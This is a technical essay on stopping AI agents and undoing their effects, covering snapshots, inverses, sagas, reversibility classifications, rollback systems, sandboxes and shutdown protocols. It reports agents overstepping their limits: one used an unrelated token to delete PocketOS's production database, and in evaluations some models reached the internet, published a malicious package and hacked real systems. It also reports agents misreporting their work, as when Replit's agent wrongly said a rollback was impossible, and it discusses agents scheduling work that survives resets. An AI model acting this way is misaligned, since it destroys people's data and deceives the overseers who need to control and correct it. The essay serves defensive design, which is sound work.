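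Deleting the job would be less effective at 02:00:01, because the scheduler might already have passed a batch of reminders to an email program. The scheduler's job list could then be empty while the emails continued to go out, as in the NATS purge. The firm would also need to stop the email program, or wait for it to finish, before reporting that the agent's work had ended.

Only two seconds separate the owner's click at 14:10:01 from the payment. If the payment service had a fence in place by 14:10:02 and checked it just before taking the money, it would refuse the €900. If the fence went up at 14:10:04, the payment would already have gone through. Zhu and Wang's protocol could still return a "quiescent" verdict with a receipt for that payment, because it uses the time of each service's own fence. The owner, who counts from the click, would have lost €900 after the halt.

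A fence designed like the one for Kafka might not stop the payment even if the firm activated it in time. If the service had already admitted the payment, the fence would wait for it to finish and then confirm that no more payments could follow. The confirmation would be true, but the contractor would already have the €900.

If the payment service only lets the owner look up a payment's status, the owner can find out whether the payment went through but can't stop it. If the service doesn't offer even that, the owner can only watch the bank account. A €900 drop in the balance would show that the payment went through, but an unchanged balance wouldn't show whether it had failed or was late.

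## Which writes can be undone?

Closing off the work an agent left behind prevents new effects but doesn't undo the old ones. After the halt, the firm still has an edited file, a changed renewal date, a customer who has read a price, a published package and €900 less in its account. For each, it can try to restore a saved copy of the earlier state, run an operation that exactly reverses the write, or take a new action that offsets it.

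### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a file, database or disk that a program saves before the agent changes anything. To undo the changes, a program writes the copy back. This doesn't require a record of what the agent did, so it works even if the agent ran a long script or gave a false account of its actions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The firm's workspace file meets all three if the firm has a snapshot. An audit log that lists the old values may meet only the first.

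Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi edited small text files, in some cases added a later change by someone else, and then compared three ways of recovering:

- Writing back the whole snapshot erased the later change every time.
- Restoring the snapshot only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit protected the later change but left the agent's edit in place too.
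- A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs. When the two overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved.

The changes in these tests happened one after another, so the results don't cover someone editing a file during the restoration.

The firm's 14:00 database backup has the same problem, since it lacks a colleague's later correction to the telephone number. The firm can keep the correction by copying only the renewal date from the backup.

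### Running an exact inverse

Putting back a single value is an example of an inverse, an operation that cancels one particular write. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call an action a reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = identity.

The inverse of a write is an action that, run after it, leaves the world as it was before the write. Deleting a new file is the inverse of creating it, and deleting the reminder job before it runs at 02:00 is the inverse of scheduling it. The inverse of changing a renewal date is writing the old date back, which is possible only if someone recorded it.

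When there are several writes, the order in which they are undone matters. Suppose the agent moved the renewal date from March to April and then from April to May. Undoing the latest change first restores the date to March, but undoing the earliest change first leaves it at April. The rollback algorithm that Zhai and colleagues print goes through the steps from earliest to latest, so a programmer who copied it literally would undo the writes in the wrong order.

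Applying an inverse leaves unrelated changes alone, unlike restoring a full snapshot. But if a colleague has since moved the renewal date to June, writing back March would overwrite her change. The program should first check that the date is still the one the agent wrote.

Some apparent inverses also leave something behind. In SQLite, a small database system, Waghmare and Sufi created a table that numbered its rows automatically and then deleted it, but an empty internal table remained. In Git, which tracks versions of code, the usual command for undoing a commit didn't restore the record of a merge that had been in progress. Deleting a table the agent created can also remove a row that someone else has since added, even though the database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted.

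### Offsetting writes with a saga

The contractor's payment has no inverse, only a refund that offsets it. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for such cases in 1987, for database work that takes too long to run as one transaction. Their method, called a saga, divides the work into steps T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which commits on its own. Each step has a compensating step C. If the work fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

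T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

The firm could treat the five writes outside its workspace as a saga. Suppose the payment service charges a fee of 1.5% and doesn't return it with a refund. After the payment goes through, the firm would work backwards:

| Write | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to contractor | request a refund of €900 | a €13.50 fee, two entries on the bank statement, and anything the contractor did with the money |
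| Published package | withdraw it from the registry | copies that people have already downloaded |
| Nightly reminder job | delete the schedule entry | a log entry, if the firm acts before 02:00 |
| Email to customer | send a correction | a customer who has read both prices |
| Change to database row | write the old renewal date back | anything the billing software did with the new date |

Undoing steps in reverse order helps when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the reminder job reads the renewal date, deleting the job first prevents a reminder from going out while the firm is repairing the customer's record.

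Compensation can also make matters worse. If the customer hadn't opened the first email, a correction would draw her attention to it.

These compensations are new writes that the firm makes after the halt. A gate such as SoundGate refuses everything from a cancelled run, so the firm would have to submit the refund under a new run with its own permission. A saga that the stopped agent was supposed to carry out itself would fail at the gate.

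### The same email in four classifications

Several researchers have classified agents' actions by how fully they can be undone, and they disagree about common cases. Zhai and colleagues use four classes. Idempotent actions change nothing, reversible ones have an exact inverse, compensable ones have an acceptable offset, and irreversible ones have no offset or only a prohibitively expensive one. The name "idempotent" is misleading, because the word usually describes an action that has no further effect when repeated. Setting a renewal date to 1 March is idempotent in this usual sense, but it still changes the database.

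Waghmare and Sufi use five levels. R0 covers reading. R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 allows a limited difference that the operator accepts. R3 is the default for destructive operations in a closed system when the tool's description is the only information available. R4 includes any tool that nobody has classified and any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. An operator can lower the level by explaining how recovery works, except for disclosures.

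*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1. Actions with an exact inverse score highest, even if the inverse works only under certain conditions. Actions that can only be compensated for score lower, depending on what the compensation loses. Actions that use something up or have an external side effect score zero.

The table applies these definitions, and Metere's two classes, to the firm's email and payment.

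| Classification | Email the customer has read | Payment that the service can refund |
|---|---|---|
| Metere | irreversible | irreversible |
| Zhai and colleagues | compensable, by sending a correction | compensable by their definition, though they list a settled transaction as irreversible |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R4 | R2, if the firm accepts the fee and the records |
| Kang and colleagues | zero | between 0 and 1 |

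Waghmare and Sufi's treatment of the email suits a halt best. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds about a task, and a correction may satisfy such a user. But it doesn't erase what the customer learned at 14:06.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 31 are in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. In that review, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher, less reversible class.

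MCP lets developers describe a tool with hints, for example that it only reads or that it can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare the class implied by these hints with the class they had assigned themselves for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. No combination of hints implies class R2, so a program that relies on them can't distinguish a refundable payment from a final one.

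Even if a write can probably be undone, that is a poor reason to skip approval. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a rule that waived approval for additions to private files if a program had saved a copy first. All 15 eligible files could be restored exactly, but 14 of the 15 waived approvals came from test runs in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent.

### How much of a task can be rolled back?

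Zhai and colleagues measure this with a reversibility ratio. If A is the set of tools available for a task, then

ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools in A) / (number of tools in A).

Suppose the firm's agent has ten tools. Four only read, three make reversible changes, and the other three send email, publish packages and make payments. The ratio of read-only and reversible tools to all tools is 7/10 = 0.7. If the firm adds ten more read-only tools, the ratio rises to 17/20 = 0.85, although the agent can still make the same irreversible writes.

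Including read-only tools raises the ratio substantially. For a task with access to all 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, the ratio would be 364/536, or 0.68, if R0 and R1 counted as the idempotent and reversible classes. Without the read-only tools, it would be 31/203, or 0.15. An operator planning for a halt should use the lower figure.

Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of n steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. At a ratio of 0.7, that is at least six such actions in 20 steps. This would follow if the agent used each tool about equally often, but an agent may check dozens of records for every payment it makes.

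Their main result is more robust because it follows directly from the definitions. If a user's new instruction conflicts with an irreversible action the agent has already taken, no planning method can fully satisfy the instruction. If it conflicts with a compensable action, the agent has to take further action to compensate. A demand for no lasting effects is the extreme case, since it conflicts with every write the agent has made.

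The ratio is still useful for comparing tasks where users change their instructions midway. Zhai and colleagues' algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, rolls back to just before it and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as starting again, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the tools were simulated, so the runs didn't test whether real services would accept cancellations.

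### What current systems undo

Rollback is rare in research on agents with lasting state. Ding and colleagues count 27 works on it out of 435, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that correct an agent's stored facts, systems that compensate for a half-finished workflow and systems that undo outside effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues therefore consider the count almost certainly too high for outside effects alone.

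| System | What it does | Does it undo external effects? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | restores the agent's conversation and workspace files | no |
| ACID-Agent | discards file changes from failed attempts | no |
| SagaLLM | runs compensating actions in reverse order | it can offset them where a suitable action exists |
| STRATUS | reverts recorded actions with a separate Undo Agent | it can reverse changes to the systems it manages, where an undo exists |
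| POLAR | blocks calls that have no good enough inverse | no; it tries to prevent them |

#### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the workspace files each time the model is about to make a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

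On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind, compared with 62.2% when the agent just carried on. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%.

When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the files but not the conversation, the success rate was 65.9%, only slightly better than when the agent carried on without rewinding. When they rewound the conversation but not the files, it fell to 43.9%, worse than restoring nothing. The agent then had no memory of changes that were still there. AgentRewind restores nothing outside the workspace, including changes made through network requests and other services. An agent restarted after a halt could be in the same position if the operator restored its memory but couldn't reverse its payments and emails.

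*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) takes a similar approach in ACID-Agent, a system for data analysis. ACID-Agent adds the results of each attempt to its workspace only after checking them, and discards failed attempts. The paper defines a transaction broadly enough to include compensation for outside actions, but the working system mainly protects its own files and memory. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes two other systems with a similar scope. It lists DeltaBox as restoring both files and running programs, and CRAB as choosing what to save from the effects visible to the operating system.

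#### SagaLLM, STRATUS and POLAR

SagaLLM applies the saga method to language models. According to Kang and colleagues, it uses model-generated logic to prepare compensating actions when it builds a workflow, then runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS divides its work into limited transactions and keeps a list of completed actions. After each transaction, it measures how severe the system's problems are and uses the result to decide whether to keep the changes or have its Undo Agent revert them. Both can therefore undo or compensate for changes outside the agent's own state, but neither can create a refund or undo function that a service lacks.

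With these systems, the recovery path is known only after the agent has acted, so Kang and colleagues built POLAR to look for one before each call. A person first writes down which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a write, POLAR uses these rules and the current data to build a sequence of inverse steps. It gives the sequence the score of its weakest step and refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a booking loses a quarter of its value, the cancellation can score at most 0.75, so POLAR refuses the booking.

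POLAR never runs the inverse sequence, and Kang and colleagues don't claim it would work. They tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models' scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18, but Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541. Stronger models often lost more from blocked calls than they gained.

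Kang and colleagues built a simplified version of SagaLLM's method for comparison, and it did better than the unguarded agent in seven of the 18 combinations. It isn't a faithful copy, so the result is weak evidence about how well SagaLLM itself performs. The task scores also don't measure how much harm either method prevented.

### When an undo comes too late or goes wrong

#### Someone may already have acted on the write

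Suppose the billing software charges the customer at 15:00 because of the new renewal date. Restoring the old date at 16:00 corrects the record but doesn't return her money. Similarly, the contractor may have spent the €900 before the firm requests a refund.

The firm can also compensate for these further effects if it can trace them. It should therefore suspend the billing software before repairing the data, and record which programs read the changed row. This works for the firm's own systems, but the firm has no record of what the contractor did with the payment.

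#### Disclosure has no inverse

Deleting a public message doesn't make the people who have read it forget it. The same is true of private data that an agent has sent to a stranger, even if the stranger promises to delete it.

An operator can sometimes make disclosed information useless, for example by changing a password that an agent has published. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to remove leaked credentials from a code repository's history and list them so that someone can replace them. Such a change isn't possible for a price, a medical record or a trade secret, which stay sensitive after the leak.

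#### The inverse may fail, or the model may write it wrongly

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then tried to move each file into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, the same error made the repair impossible, because the agent looked for the files in the missing folder.

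An agent can also wrongly report that a write cannot be undone. Vanlightly recounts that Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

A repair may appear successful when it isn't. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, an agent overwrote six deliberately damaged test files with valid ones. It later created new damaged files. The software rejected these as it had the originals, but their contents were different. In a separate run, AgentRewind recovered the originals because it had saved them before the mistake.

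The best response is to avoid relying on the model to undo writes. A separate program can save the earlier state and restore it, and engineers can write and test compensating actions in advance. POLAR excludes model-drafted rules until someone approves them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people can get these rules wrong too, as the leftovers in SQLite and Git suggest.

Even a correct compensation can fail if, for example, the payment service is down. The saga then stops halfway, and a program or a person has to retry the refund. Each refund needs its own key, as payments do.

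#### A restored agent may repeat the write

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause a second payment. If the firm restores the agent to its state at 14:09, the agent has no memory of paying the contractor and may pay again. The payment service's protection against duplicates may not block the second payment, because the agent can generate a new identifier that makes the request look new.

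*ACRFence* (2026) proposes a safeguard at the tool boundary. It records every irreversible call, including the tool, the arguments and the circumstances. After a restoration, a language model compares each new call with this record and ignores details that normally vary, such as request identifiers and times. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and doesn't run the call again.
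- If the call differs in substance, such as a payment to another recipient, ACRFence blocks it, shows the agent the earlier record and requires it to start an explicitly separate branch of work.
- If the call would reuse a credential that the agent has already used up, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

The last case matters because a restored checkpoint may contain a one-time approval that the agent has already used. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), ACRFence demonstrates these dangers with a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues. The safeguard relies on a language model to judge whether two calls mean the same thing, so a wrong judgment could allow a second payment or block a legitimate one.

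AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by reading the results of earlier steps from its log instead of running them again. But it discards the steps after the chosen checkpoint, and if one of them made a payment, discarding it would not undo the payment. The agent's note to itself might mention the payment, but AgentRewind would not block a second one.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database with a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

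PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Crane explains that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which it guessed belonged only to the test environment. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The whole event took nine seconds, so a person watching would have had little chance to stop it.

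Railway kept its customers' ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed both. The most recent backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Customers arrived at car-rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

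Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that the data was recovered. Cooper said his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Many accounts of the incident were written before the recovery and give the impression that the loss was permanent.

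Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own explanation, adds that the deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. PocketOS couldn't have restored the data alone, so the deletion failed Waghmare and Sufi's condition that recovery must not need another person's help. Help was available, but PocketOS didn't know for more than a day whether it would work.

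The recovery didn't undo the disruption at the rental counters or the hours of manual work. PocketOS had been running on its three-month-old backup in the meantime, so someone would have had to combine any new bookings with the recovered data. Replacing the backup with the recovered database would have lost those bookings, just as restoring a whole snapshot erased later edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

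Railway's control panel already let customers cancel a deletion within 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that interface and to backup deletions.

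## Can writes be held back or kept inside a boundary?

Railway's 48-hour delay protects its customers by letting them change their minds while the data still exists. An operator can similarly delay an agent's other writes by letting the agent work on drafts and copies and releasing the results later. Confinement goes further by keeping the agent's writes inside a store the operator fully controls.

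### Working on a draft

*Cordon* holds back each task's writes until the task ends. When the agent edits a file, the system changes a shadow copy of the workspace and leaves the real files as they were. The agent's later steps read this copy, so the agent can build on its own edits. When the agent tries to send an email or call an outside service, the system puts the request in an outbox, along with a record of the earlier results that the content came from. At the end of the task, the system checks the file changes and requests together. It then either copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved requests, or discards both.

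This makes a halt much simpler. If the owner stops the agent halfway through a task, only a draft and an unsent outbox remain, and a program can delete both. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon typically discarded the draft in about 4 milliseconds and left no differences in the files. Two common ways of resetting files with Git each left a median of 73 differences.

Checking the whole task at once can also reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and post the summary to a staff chat, which may give away the key. The researchers built 45 workflows with risks of this kind. An ordinary agent made the harmful write in all 45, and imitations of existing defences prevented 14. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for, so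 the result is weak evidence that it would stop other kinds.

### The output commit problem

Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced the same question long before agents existed. A program that regularly saves its state can recover from a crash by returning to the last saved version, but this doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Like the restored agent that pays the contractor twice, the program may have no record of what it has already sent.

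The output commit problem is deciding when such a program can safely send something out. The usual rule is that a system that may roll back must not release output it might have to retract, so the program should save the state that led to the payment before it pays.

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng et al., 2026) applies this rule, without naming it, by withholding an agent's payment. The paper's guarantee covers only state that the system alone can modify and that it can restore. The firm can restore its customer database from a backup, but the guarantee doesn't cover the database because colleagues also edit it. The guarantee does cover a private copy of one customer's record, so the agent can work on that copy freely. The problem returns when the firm merges the copy into the shared database, where a colleague may have changed the same record.

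In one experiment, Jia and colleagues killed 80 sessions at four points in a tool call, and all 80 recovered and finished. A recovered session repeats any call whose result it hadn't recorded, which is safe only if repeating the call does no harm. The tools in the paper's main tests acted only on simulated tasks, so the results don't show how well the system would withhold a real payment.

An agent must hold its output longer to protect against a halt than to protect against a crash. A crashed program goes back only to its last saved state, so it can send output as soon as it has saved the work behind it. An owner who halts an agent may want to reject everything since the start of the task, including the saved work. If the firm's agent saved its state every minute, protecting against crashes would delay an email by a minute at most, but protecting against a halt would delay it until the owner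 approved it or gave up the option of rejecting the task.

### How much delay does this cause?

On the 45 workflows, the average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with it when the test granted every approval, an increase of 22.7%. Waiting for approval accounts for all of the increase. Excluding that wait, tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, partly because Cordon ended some unsafe runs early.

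Those approvals followed a preset policy, and a busy person would take longer. If the firm's owner went through the outbox once an hour, writes would wait an average of 30 minutes.

Reads, however, don't have to wait, and several systems use this to make agents faster. They guess an agent's next steps and start on them early, even though they may have to discard some of the work. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weak model runs searches and lookups without supervision, and a stronger model reviews its progress only when the weak model is about to change something. The agents in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) start work before they have all the information they need. They run lookups immediately but hold every write until a final confirmation. If they cancel a call, they also cancel any calls that depended on it.

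Other designs let the guessed steps include some writes. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) runs these steps in an isolated draft that leaves the live state unchanged. *AOSpec* (2026) allows changes to files and running programs because current sandboxes can reverse them, but it excludes any effect that a sandbox can't isolate. *TomasuLLM* (2026) permits an external effect only if a real execution, based on work the task has already committed, justifies it. All five systems aim for speed, yet none allows an external write based on a guess. An operator who holds writes back for safety can therefore let much of the remaining work run at full speed.

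### When the agent needs an answer

Some tasks can't continue until someone outside replies. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, and this gives the agent real confirmations to work with. If the flight falls through, the system cancels the other bookings, possibly for a fee. The system holds the email, tells the agent it is queued, and sends it only after the whole trip is settled.

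The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not be sent, for example because the task had failed or timed out, and 500 that should. Atomix sent none of the first group and all of the second. A saga, which acts first and compensates afterwards, sent 400 of the unwanted emails. Atomix's protection depends on someone labelling every tool correctly. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix didn't hold its messages, and 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

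Neither approach works for a write that is irreversible and also needs an answer. Suppose the customer replies to the firm's price with a counter-offer, and the agent has to negotiate. The firm can hold only one message at a time, not the whole negotiation, because a notice that the email is in a queue can't replace her reply. With an average wait of 30 minutes, three rounds of offers would take an extra hour and a half, and each round would add another email that nobody can recall.

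When several writes are held, Atomix releases them one after another, so an email may announce a payment that then fails permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no program placed in front of the services can prevent this, because the services themselves would need a shared procedure for committing writes together. A halt partway through a release could leave the same half-finished result. The firm should therefore order the releases so that the writes that are hardest to undo come last. Here, it would make the refundable payment before sending the email.

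### Keeping writes inside a boundary

Butler Lampson named the confinement problem in a 1973 note about how to run a program without letting it leak its user's data. As *Reachability, Not Observation* points out, the problem covered every channel from the beginning, including those nobody had thought to list. For example, a program with no network connection might still send a signal by slowing down a computer it shares with others.

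An operator who worries about writes can ignore some of these channels, because a signal matters only if it leads to a change in the protected state. But listing every channel is still difficult. An operator could easily miss, for example, the folder whose files the billing program turns into invoices.

Current systems usually confine agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. In Cordon's sandbox, a command can read the system files it needs but can write only to a temporary copy of the workspace. It has no network access by default. A tool that needs the network must go through a local program that connects only to approved addresses. When the command finishes, the sandbox finds every changed file and adds the changes to the task's draft.

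The approved list limits where the agent can connect, but not necessarily what it can do there. A storage service that the agent needs for downloads may accept uploads at the same address. In that case, the operator must also block uploads or give the agent a read-only credential.

Sandboxes also take time to set up. Cordon copies the workspace before each command, so commands take longer to start in large projects.

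### Containing an agent across time

Restricting an agent's access now doesn't remove what it has already left in place for later. The inventory of 143 tools mentioned earlier is an attempt to measure what remains. Its author asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool available in one session and classify them by their effects. The table divides the 66 tools whose effects survive a complete reset into six classes, counting each tool once, under its most lasting effect.

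| What survives a reset | Tools |
|---|---|
| Commits to a code repository, changes to outside services and published material | 46 |
| Messages already delivered | 10 |
| Other agents it has started | 6 |
| Activations scheduled for later | 4 |
| Total | 66 of 143 |

*Reachability, Not Observation* concludes that an agent of this kind "is contained in time, not in space". While idle, the agent may have no open connection to cut and no working memory to erase, but it may have scheduled a task that will wake it the next morning with a message it wrote to itself. An operator who looks only at the idle agent would miss that task.

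The paper adds that removing the agent's network tools would close none of the six channels. This follows partly from treating "reaching the network" as a separate class from sending messages or publishing, both of which normally use a network. Disconnecting every machine that carries out the agent's tool calls would stop new messages. The inventory supports the narrower conclusion that blocking the sandbox's own network access isn't enough if the program around the agent can send messages and schedule jobs from outside the sandbox.

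The evidence is also limited. It comes from one session, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. Nobody reset the agent to see what survived, and the inventory doesn't include the permission checks that might block a call.

The paper's calculations show why watching for a short time gives little protection. If a channel opens in one period out of T, and an operator watches w consecutive periods starting at a random point, the chance of seeing it open is

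min(1, w/T).

The firm's reminder job runs briefly once a day. Someone who monitored outgoing email for six hours from a random starting time would have a 25% chance (6/24) of noticing it. They would find it immediately by reading the scheduler's list of jobs.

The same reasoning applies to an air gap, which keeps a computer off every network. An inspector will almost always find such a computer disconnected, but the Stuxnet malware reached its target on removable media that people carried in.

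#### Agents that start other agents

A sub-agent can start more sub-agents, so refusing most requests may not be enough. If each agent tries to start b others, and the operator approves each attempt with probability p, the average number of new agents per agent is

m = b × p.

If m, the average number of agents that each agent starts, is 1 or less, the population is certain to die out (except where every agent starts exactly one other). If m is greater than 1, the population may grow without limit. If each agent makes eight attempts to start another, m is 2 even when the operator refuses three-quarters of the requests, so the population tends to double with each generation. In simulations with eight attempts per agent, the population never reached 100,000 when m was 0.9, but it did in 21% of runs when m was 1.1.

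This model assumes that each approval is independent of the others, but a person who noticed a flood of requests would probably start refusing them all. A limit on the total number of agents is more reliable because it works at any approval rate. The simulation used a limit of 4,096, but a small firm could set it at five.

These results suggest putting the agent's scheduler, shared memory and sub-agents in the same sandbox as the agent, so that deleting the sandbox would delete them too. But this would also delete any scheduled work the firm wanted to keep, such as a backup.

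### When the boundary isn't there

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from tests of its models' hacking abilities. In six of those runs, a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests' instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

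In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then gained access to more of that company's infrastructure.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This isn't a failure rate for sandboxes, because the connection may have been open in many other runs where the model never used it. How long the problem lasted may be more worrying. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until the review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of that month hadn't detected the activity either.

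Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says its newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real, while an older model, Opus 4.7, realised this and carried on. Anthropic is judging its own products, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. For confinement, the models' intentions matter less than the fact that only a false statement in a prompt separated them from the internet. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

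Those checks might not have been enough against the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face the same month. The agents escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so even a correctly configured environment could have failed to contain them.

### Shutting down a confined agent

Lu responds to incidents like these with two boundaries, one inside the other. Evaluators may relax some safeguards in the inner sandbox to see what an agent does, while the outer boundary still blocks access to the real world. A separate verifier tests whether that block works. If an agent's activity could affect real systems or people outside, the evaluators must stop it immediately.

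Lu also asks for a coordinated shutdown that covers everything the agent has set in motion:

1. Throughout the test, the evaluation environment records the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions that work uses. The agents can't change these records.
2. Before stopping an agent, the shutdown controller disables anything that the stop would trigger. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes it over.
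3. The controller cancels running and pending tasks, turns off schedules and revokes access. This includes agents that were only helping with the evaluation.
4. It also disables saved instructions and altered settings that could restart the work.
5. The verifier checks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions.
6. Before anyone restarts the test, people check its configuration and review any saved state that they plan to reuse.

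The verifier's checks shouldn't delay an urgent stop. If the records are incomplete, the evaluators may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure they stop all of the agent's work.

Lu presents this as a design and reports no tests of it. The verifier's list also leaves out messages in transit, which Zhu and Wang's protocol accounts for one by one. That omission matters less inside a sandbox, because an evaluator who controls every machine there can shut them all down. A firm whose agent uses other companies' services can't shut down those companies' machines.

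### Which of the six writes can wait?

| Write | Can the firm keep it inside a boundary? | What would the task lose if the firm held it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to workspace file | yes | nothing, unless someone needs the notes at once |
| Change to database row | yes, on a private copy | the billing software uses the old date until the firm merges the change |
| Email to customer | only as a draft | time, and any reply the agent needs |
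| Nightly reminder job | yes, but the reminders themselves have to leave | nothing, if the owner approves the job before 02:00 |
| Published package | only while the agent builds and tests it | users receive the new version later |
| Payment to contractor | no | the contractor receives the money later |

The reminder job is the easiest outward-facing write to hold back, because the owner could review it any time before 02:00 without delaying any reminders.

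The package is nearly as easy. The agent could publish it to a private registry inside the boundary, install it from there and run its tests. That would show whether the package worked, and only the final step would have to wait for the owner.

Holding the payment is harmless if the contractor has finished the job and the invoice isn't due for a week. But if the contractor won't start work until paid, and the agent needs the result for its next step, the task stops until the owner approves the payment.

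Timing matters most for the email. A customer comparing suppliers over several days won't notice a 30-minute wait, but if she has to choose by 14:15, a price still in the outbox at 14:30 will arrive too late to win the sale.

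## What is gained and lost by taking irreversible tools away?

In capability removal, the operator denies the agent the tools or permissions it would need to make a class of writes. If the firm's agent had never had an email tool, the owner would have had no email to worry about at 14:10:01. The agent could still have drafted the price, and an employee could have sent it before the customer made her choice.

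The main advantage of taking irreversible tools away is that it requires neither a fast halt nor a working undo. But an agent can sometimes do the same thing without the removed tool, and a firm that takes away a payment tool can no longer rely on the agent to make payments.

### From no tool to one approved payment

An operator can remove a capability completely or only in part. The table shows what each option would mean for the contractor's €900.

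| What the agent has | What it can do about the invoice | What can still happen after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| No payment tool | tell the owner that the invoice is due | nothing |
| Read-only access to the account | also check whether the firm has already paid | nothing, unless a lookup discloses data |
| A draft-only tool | prepare the payment for the owner to submit | nothing, unless someone submits the draft |
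| A permission that expires with the subtask | pay, until the subtask ends | a payment already on its way goes through |
| Release of a single call | pay once a person has approved this payment | a payment approved just before the halt goes through |

A draft-only tool is safe only if no other program acts on the drafts. If a firm's mail server automatically sends everything in the drafts folder at 17:00, the agent can still send email by saving a draft there.

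The operator also has to know which tools to remove, and tool labels are a poor guide. Waghmare and Sufi point out that, under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's read-only and destructive hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

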